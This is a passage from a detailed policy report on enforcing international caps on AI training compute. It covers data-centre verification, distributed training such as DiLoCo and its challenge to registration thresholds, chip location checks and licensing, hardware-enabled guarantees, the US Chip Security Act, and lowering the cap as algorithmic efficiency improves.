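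However, closing a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would waste roughly $3 million of computing a day at the prices Clark uses to estimate training costs. It would also conflict with MIRI's promise that people could keep using existing models. A treaty could reduce the cost by letting operators choose which racks to put under close monitoring and keeping only the rest switched off.

The blogger David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, because the technical tools are not ready. Better tools would let them reopen, which would make governments more willing to sign.

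### Prototypes and designs

| Method | State in December 2026 | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, seals and cameras | exist, in nuclear safeguards | a right of access to AI data centres |
| Verified power-off | meters and switches exist | the same access, and authority to cut the power |
| Rhythm detection | suitable meters exist; software tested only on simulated data | trials at real data centres |
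| Current probes on chips | laboratory prototypes | trials on large clusters, and protection against tampering |
| Re-running declared work | pilot on one rack | tests that reliably expose faked results |
| Taps between racks or servers | pilot on one rack | vetted devices in large numbers |
| Taps between individual chips | design | redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Trusted clusters secured by rival states | design | an agreed procedure and a built example |

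*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that a small group of engineers was working on the technology. One of the companies involved, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines re-running with network taps on a rack of H200s. Amodo also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too, so its results should be more informative than a developer's own demonstration.

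Interest in the field is growing. A meeting in May drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. In a July letter reported by Fortune (2026), leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development and called for international coordination in building them.

Developers of these tools disagree about what to build first. One approach is to verify that a site does nothing but serve approved models, which could support a complete pause on training. The other is to verify that permitted training stays below a limit, which is what a cap requires. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers the second approach technically harder but warns against putting nearly all the effort into the first. If only the first method were ready, an enforcer relying on it would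 have to forbid all training at the sites it monitored.

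## Training spread over many small sites

Satellites find large buildings, and power meters check data centres the enforcer already knows about. Neither helps much against distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on chips at many small sites joined by ordinary networks. Researchers have made this far more practical since 2023.

### Why training normally needs one cluster

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and exchange results after every step to keep the copies identical. Each exchange is about as large as the model itself. Links between servers in a cluster carry tens of gigabytes per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times less.

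Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days at home internet speeds. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years.

Reliability is the other obstacle. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that a single failure stops the whole training run because all the chips work in step. Even in Meta's purpose-built cluster, the training of Llama 3.1 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

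### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It lets the copies drift apart for a while:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites average their changes: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_old − θ_m). Here M is the number of sites, θ_old the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θ_m the parameters that site m has reached.
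4. An "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update the shared parameters, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then starts again from the result.

With H set to 500, the sites send 500 times less data, with only a small loss of quality in the original experiments. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, using eight sites instead of one wastes about a third of the compute, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result.

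A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the connection never has to carry everything at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, and the rest catch up later. In tests with eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections that data centres can already get.

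### What developers have trained this way

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs that one organisation coordinates across its own sites from "decentralised" runs, in which a community contributes the chips. Large companies do the first kind mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site. Both companies' sites are still large enough for an enforcer to see.

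Runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. The table lists four, with compute calculated from C = 6ND where the developers gave no figure. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of a 10^24 FLOP cap | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 6% | 33% on MMLU |
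| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 29% | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 48% | 67% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3% | close to a run in one cluster |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model of that name with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster in 2023. Covenant-72B did slightly better on MMLU and slightly worse on several other tests. Its training run was still the largest published run of its kind in May 2026. Pluralis-8B, which followed in July, was much smaller, but most of its 330 contributing machines used consumer graphics cards. Its training run achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

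Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025. That is about a two-thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP cap, but nearly half of MIRI's cap. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but it doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

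These community projects are public, so an enforcer could easily find them, but stopping them might be harder. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network would have no off-switch and nobody clearly responsible for it, though no project was fully decentralised when they wrote. The recent runs still had central points where an authority could intervene. A single program admitted machines to the Pluralis-8B run, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service. Those participants might also have been easy to identify under MIRI's treaty, because the project expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents, just above the treaty's registration threshold of 16.

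### A simulation of secret runs

A secret training run by a single organisation is a more serious problem for a cap. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found in simulation that sites each too small to require registration under any proposal could together exceed the thresholds in MIRI's treaty, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The hardware would cost under $2 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

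The main uncertainty is that the simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments. Rahman, a MIRI researcher, fitted its main efficiency factors to models with at most 16 billion parameters, trained as at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the basic finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The published results do not extend to 10^27 FLOP.

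The simulation also suggests that a violator's distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single cluster with a fifth of that compute. A cap counts the wasted operations too, so a distributed run would exceed the cap with a weaker model than a conventional run would produce.

### Which countermeasures work

Rahman rated six countermeasures. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested the measures against a real secret network.

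| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against companies and other private groups | Effectiveness against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Registration threshold based on memory | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |
| Limits on internet speed | high | low | extreme |
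| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

A chip registry works however widely the owner spreads the chips, and a distributed run needs more of them. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much over ordinary connections as in one cluster. If the number of chips also triples, a 100-day run would need about 8,700 H100-equivalents instead of 2,900. The run would become possible if the enforcer lost track of one in 5,700 of the world's 50 million, compared with one in 17,000 for a single cluster. The registry's task is therefore easier, but its records would still have to be extremely accurate.

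The "high" rating applies to a registry combined with chips that can prove their location, a function that many existing chips lack and cannot acquire. Without it, inspectors would have to do spot checks in person, which takes longer for many small sites than for a few large ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues showed that one run can combine different generations of hardware, so unregistered old chips could supplement registered new ones. This strengthens the case for tracing chips sold before the registry began.

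Spreading a run over many sites creates more potential whistleblowers, because people have to buy, install and maintain the equipment at each one. If each person who knows about a run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent with 20 people and 87 per cent with 200. But a technician who services a single small site may not realise that it is part of anything illegal, so a reward programme should cover reports of unregistered chips as well as forbidden training. MIRI argues that no violator could rely on the silence of everyone who services tens of thousands of sites, but a run just above MIRI's own cap of 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites.

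The length of a run also affects the chance of discovery. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest training run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A run longer than T would fall behind one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. T is about four and a half months at today's growth rates, and Rahman estimates that it would be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three. If a secret network had a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, its chance of being exposed would be about 21 per cent over four and a half months and 71 per cent over two years. However, a violator could choose a shorter run, and Rahman finds that even six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds by a wide margin.

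As with single clusters, purchase records would expose a private company's multi-billion-dollar training run far more easily than one costing less than $2 million. A state can hide spending in a secret budget, so investigators would have to rely more on intelligence and foreign sellers' records to detect its runs.

Challenge inspections are especially useful here because equipment at one site may contain evidence that leads to the others. Rahman cites as a precedent the United States and Russia, which inspected each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Because training with the newer methods can continue after some sites are lost, Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

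### Adding memory to the registration rule

MIRI's draft treaty originally used only computing speed to decide which clusters had to be registered. The threshold was 16 H100-equivalents, and chips at different sites counted together if they were connected at more than 25 gigabits per second or worked on the same job. Spreading a forbidden run over small sites was therefore already illegal. But an inspector who found one such site would have had to prove that it belonged to a larger network, and the owner could deny it.

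In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit, so a cluster now also needs registration if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In basic DiLoCo, every site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so the limit restricts how large a model unregistered sites can train. Rahman calculates that it cuts the maximum size by about 60 per cent. A violator would have to train a smaller model on far more data than is efficient, or divide each copy between several sites, which requires more communication and lowers quality.

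Rahman estimates that the change would require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50 per cent. MIRI's announcement instead says that the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model "nearly doubles". The number of sites probably matters more than the added cost, because each additional site means more work for the violator and more chances for a whistleblower or inspector to expose the violation.

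The rule also makes violations easier to prove, because an inspector who finds an unregistered site above the limit only has to check the hardware, not show what it computed. But the limit does not help anyone find the site, and a site that stays below both limits is still legal to own.

Few ordinary users would notice the change. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of this memory, half the limit, and computers for rendering films generally use a different type. The burden will grow as chips improve. Seven of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips together already exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit.

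### Why internet traffic reveals little

An enforcer would have difficulty spotting the sites by their regular exchanges of data, because most internet traffic is encrypted and an outside observer can see only how much data passes between which addresses. Rahman calculates that even a run above 10^25 FLOP would need less capacity at each site than an average American home connection provides, so little would distinguish a training site from other users. The operator also has considerable freedom over when to send the data. Rahman calls for more research but expects the violator to keep the advantage.

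Kryś and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful in 2025. They suggested that data volumes and addresses might reveal a training run divided among cloud firms if the firms shared information. This is more plausible for rented chips, because cloud firms also have customer and usage records.

Limiting internet speeds would hinder private violators more, but the limits would have to apply to almost everyone, since there are too many fast connections to audit.

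### Does distributed training defeat a cap?

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position and warns that frontier training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

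Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but do not reduce the amount they need. They expect large companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz make a similar case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They say that only about a dozen companies own enough capacity for frontier training, and that governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Their argument that secret sites would need conspicuous new fibre-optic cables looks weaker now that Covenant-72B has been trained over the ordinary internet.

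For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, Kryś and colleagues have the better argument. Distributed training weakens satellite monitoring, because a hidden run can use the combined capacity of all the sites that satellites miss. But the violator would still need hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, all from a few manufacturers, and tracking those does not require control over every computer.

Mueller's objection is much stronger against a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that cap would take a tiny share of the world's chips, and a practical registry would leave out consumer graphics cards like those that trained Pluralis-8B. At that run's pace, volunteers would need more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about five months to reach 10^23, MIRI's separate limit for post-training.

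Post-training is also easier to distribute, because reinforcement learning requires less communication between sites. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to post-train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though they say the distributed method may not be the cause.

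## Verification and limits built into the chips

The chip registry that Rahman rated highly as a countermeasure to distributed training works only if the chips can verify their location. Location verification is the least ambitious hardware-enabled mechanism and the only one in commercial use. Other designs would make a chip stop working without a current licence, limit which chips it can exchange data with at high speed, record what it trains, or halt a training run when it reaches the compute cap.

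### Proving where a chip is

The most promising kind of location check measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. AI Frontiers describes the basic procedure:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures the round-trip time.
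4. Other servers repeat the test, which narrows down the area where the chip can be.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also delay it. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that it works badly indoors, and IAPS considers it easier to falsify.

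Only signal delay and physical inspections met all the criteria in CSET's 2026 study. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that the others, such as video inspections and satellite positioning, all failed on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

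Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in the method and recommends inspections as a follow-up. A chip with no internet connection cannot reply, and someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests.

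Rahman assumes that many existing chips cannot be given a location function, whereas AI Frontiers reports that a firmware update would be enough. Chip age probably explains most of the difference. Developers have built working prototypes on H100s, but older chips may have no suitable key.

Automatic checks would make a registry much more useful because a server can query every chip instead of a sample. Suppose a registry lists 20 million H100-equivalent chips, and 0.1 per cent of them fail to reply on an ordinary day because they are broken or offline. If a violator hid the 290,000 chips needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, the number of unresponsive chips would rise from 20,000 to about 310,000. Hiding the 290 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time would raise it only to about 20,290.

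### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The company told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool to combat GPU smuggling. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software combines signal delay with other readings from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also keep sending staff to check customers' sites.

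Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even if each is worth 2.5 H100-equivalents, that is only about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold. The new requirement also leaves out American cloud companies and firms that buy chips for their own use. Google may already have a similar system, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say its parent company tracks its own AI chips. A treaty body would need access to these companies' results, and some way to check them, before it could rely on either system.

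### The Chip Security Act

American legislators want to require location checks on exported chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds that the revision doubled most of the deadlines.

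| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | within 180 days | within one year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | within 180 days | within one year |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it considers appropriate | compulsory | optional |

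The committee text accepts several types of mechanism, including facility inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman reads the text as letting the Commerce Department choose among them, but the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that companies would decide. If so, they could choose attestation, which relies only on the company's word. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so owners would have time to move chips.

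The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design computer chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

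In MIT Technology Review's view, this admission went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop." Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence, about two weeks after Foster's interview, makes it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible. Still, nobody has tested them on tens of millions of chips or against a government determined to defeat them.

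The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval needed to attach them, with the final text expected within days. Congress still has to vote on that text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

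The act would be a modest start toward enforcing a training cap, because it covers only chips sent abroad or transferred between foreign holders, and most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. One clause would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory because a later treaty could use it. The record would in effect be the foreign half of a chip registry.

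### What a location does not show

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore. Its location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

An owner who honestly reports the location of every chip can still exceed the cap at a declared site without moving any chips. Location checks therefore help the enforcer find missing chips, but it needs another way to supervise the chips whose locations it already knows.

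### Licences and limits on connections

A time-limited licence would make a hidden chip useless once the licence expired. An authority would issue a signed digital licence for a single chip, valid for a few months, and the chip's firmware would not run without it. To renew the licence, the owner would have to show that the chip was still at its registered site, or let inspectors in. In 2025, Foster planned to have regulators write rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced chips.

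A licence limits how much computing a stolen or hidden chip can do before it stops, but it does not prove anything about what the chip computes. With 90-day licences and 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden cluster would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^27 FLOP before the licences ran out, but only 320 to reach 10^24. Weekly licences would raise the number needed for 10^24 to about 4,100, but a failure of the licensing system would then cause much more disruption.

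Aguirre believes current chips could support a first version of licensing, but owners of chips sold without a licence requirement would have to install an update to add one, and those with something to hide would not. Licensing would therefore work best on chips that are locked before they leave the factory.

Another approach is to limit the size of clusters. The manufacturer or a regulator would assign each chip to a fixed group. The chips would identify each other by secret keys and exchange data at high speed only within their group. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses. A group of 256 H100-equivalents would need about 310 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but less than four months to reach 10^24.

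Limiting high-speed links is less effective now that methods such as DiLoCo let separate groups of chips train one model over slow connections. A limit would still make a forbidden run less efficient, but it could no longer guarantee to prevent one. It would also probably require new chips or network equipment, because it has to cover every fast connection.

### Logs that inspectors can sample

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes making chips keep evidence of what they trained. The scheme has three parts:

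1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can check later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those parameters.
3. Governments track the chip supply, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster outside the system.

Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each snapshot. They can then test the explanation by repeating parts of the declared training. A snapshot that fits no declared run is evidence of a violation. Inspectors can also calculate a run's training compute from a complete record of the run.

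Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, each saving one snapshot a day at a random time, and the developer secretly uses 1,000 of them to reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. A sample of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,000. If the developer used all 100,000 chips for the run, more than a quarter would hold a snapshot of it, but the run would finish in seven hours. The scheme is therefore much better at proving a violation than at stopping one, unless the run is long or the inspectors can read the logs remotely.

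Because firmware does the logging, existing chips might be able to take part. The difficulty is preventing the owner from replacing the firmware or deleting the logs.

### A processor that could stop a run

Petrie and colleagues propose a more complete system, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip, together with its memory, would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that can inspect all the data and instructions going in and out. To enforce a cap, it could work like this:

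1. The guarantee processors record the computation that their chips contribute to a model.
2. They exchange signed records, so that the count covers the whole cluster.
3. They produce a proof that the total is below the cap, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.
4. If the rules installed on them include the cap, they refuse to continue a run that would exceed it.

If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can destroy the chip. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless its owner regularly installs firmware updates, for example every three months. A group of states could control the rules jointly, so that no single government could change them.

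Limits built into the chips are the only mechanism described here that could both count the operations a cap limits and stop a training run when it reaches the cap. Programmers would first have to settle the disputes about post-training, synthetic data and distillation with rules precise enough for a processor to apply. The processors would also have to detect when a new job continued the training of an older model. Even then, they could not monitor chips outside the system.

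Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Some components come from ordinary commercial security. For example, when Petrie and colleagues wrote, Nvidia's chips could already encrypt and verify work on a single chip, and the company had suggested that its next generation would do this across several chips at once. An enclosure that can withstand a hostile state is much harder to build, because that state would have the hardware in its own buildings.

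| Mechanism | What it shows or limits | On chips already sold? | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | the chip is within a certain distance | yes, on recent chips | in commercial use |
| Time-limited licence | how long a hidden chip can run | perhaps, if the owner installs an update | design; US bill planned |
| Limit on high-speed links | how large a conventional cluster can be | probably not | design |
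| Sampled training logs | which models the chips trained | perhaps, through firmware | design |
| Flexible guarantees | total training compute, with an optional stop at the cap | mostly not | design, with some components available |

### How long it takes to replace the chips

A location check that needs only software could spread within a year or so. Mechanisms that need new hardware have to wait until manufacturers have designed them and old chips have worn out.

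Suppose the design takes three years, every chip sold afterwards includes the mechanism, and chips last six years. If annual sales keep growing by a factor g, the share of all chips ever sold that have the mechanism y years after its launch is roughly:

share = 1 − g^(−y)

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold per year, the share of working chips with the mechanism would be 60 per cent after one year and 84 per cent after two, so most of the stock would have it four years from now. If a treaty instead froze sales at about the 2026 level of 30 million H100-equivalents a year, half of the working chips would have it after six years and all after nine.

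The faster path is worse for a cap. If growth continued, about 780 million H100-equivalents without the mechanism would exist by the launch date. If a registry failed to track one in a thousand, the missing chips could together reach 10^27 FLOP in 37 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If sales were frozen, 140 million H100-equivalents would lack the mechanism at launch, and the same rate of loss would mean the missing chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in about seven months. Either way, the enforcer would have to keep track of old chips until the last of them wore out, about nine years from now.

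The design phase could easily take longer. Rehman calculates that under the House committee's text, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passed.

### Objections

Critics worry that a compulsory function would give hackers a new way into the chips. The trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this circular because the associations also oppose the deployment that would test it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the 2025 bill would have required the commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms created no exploitable weaknesses. A legal requirement cannot guarantee that, but a small program that signs and returns a number is much easier to examine than a processor that inspects everything a chip does. For the more ambitious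 design, Petrie and colleagues want all the technology to be open source so that rival states can audit it.

China has objected most strongly to the possibility of remote shutdown. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and switched off remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Days later a senior US official confirmed that the US was exploring better location tracking (Bloomberg, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025).

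The bill's supporters answer that it prohibits kill switches, and IAPS points out that a location check cannot disable a chip without further mechanisms. This defends location checks well, but not licences or automatic limits, which work because they can stop a chip. China would have little reason to accept these controls if only the US government could issue the licences. Joint control by several states would answer the objection better, provided each could verify that the others had no secret access.

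The surveillance objection is weaker. A delay check shows roughly where a chip is, often to no better than a few hundred kilometres, and reveals nothing about the owner's data. Training logs and guarantee processors handle far more sensitive information, so their privacy depends on the encryption working as designed.

American chipmakers also fear losing sales. CSIS warns that mandatory tracking could damage trust in American technology, and some buyers might turn to Huawei. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that reliable checks could instead let the government approve more exports. One reseller's reaction supports this argument. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American export rules put honest customers through time-consuming extra compliance, and that it was too early to say whether business would slow. His company would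 adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. A treaty that put the same functions into Chinese chips would remove most of Huawei's advantage, but Beijing would first have to agree to require them.

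## Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

Replacing the world's AI chips could take nine years, and during that time a fixed cap would restrict developers less and less as they learned to reach the same capability with less compute. In *The Closing Window*, the MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) writes that a developer could train a dangerous model at a monitored site without breaking the cap, so governments would have to lower it. Barnett adds that developers could eventually train the same model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to regulating AI through compute.

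### How fast efficiency improves

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Researchers usually express its growth as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated this factor at about three, based on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Many policy papers still rely on that estimate, although it covers only pre-training.

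More recent estimates differ widely. The highest come from a simple method that Ho and others used as a check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They picked a level of capability, found the first model to reach it, then looked for later models that reached it with less compute than any before. The required compute typically fell about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold. Their main statistical method gave a sixfold fall per year.

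Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, applied the simple method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median result was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the same company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier. It used about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth as much as the older model. MIRI's cap would have allowed the newer model but not the older one.

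Experiments on small models give much lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern components from small language models to measure how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one.

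Gains that grow with scale could explain much of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to about 10^22 FLOP and estimated a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also worked at small scale, training models of up to 10^19 FLOP with the published methods and data collections of different years. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a total gain of 12-fold, and better model design gave 3.7-fold. They warn that some improvements help only at scales larger than they could test.

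The estimates also measure different things. Scher measures "catch-up", in which developers match a capability someone has already reached. They can use the earlier model to generate training data, and they know the goal is possible. Reaching a new capability with less compute may be harder. Catch-up estimates are better for predicting how soon small developers could reproduce an existing dangerous model, but they may overstate how quickly anyone working under a cap could surpass all existing models.

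Benchmarks also bias the estimates upward, because developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. One commenter called Scher's method unreliable but still forecast that the compute needed to match one leading model would fall about 13-fold in the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

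Treaty drafters should not assume that a low cap will loosen more slowly than a high one. It might if the biggest algorithmic gains appear only in large runs, but the Qwen comparison shows a rapid gain just below 10^24 FLOP.

### Indexing the cap

An indexed cap changes on a schedule or by formula. To hold capability constant, the formula is:

K(t) = K0 / r^t

A starting cap of K0 falls to K0/r^t after t years, where r is the yearly efficiency gain. At r = 3, a cap of 10^25 FLOP falls to 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. At r = 10, it falls in the same time to 10^22, the level at which MIRI's treaty would only begin to supervise training.

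| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain (r) | What it covers | A 10^25 FLOP cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | pre-training of small models | 2.6 × 10^24 |
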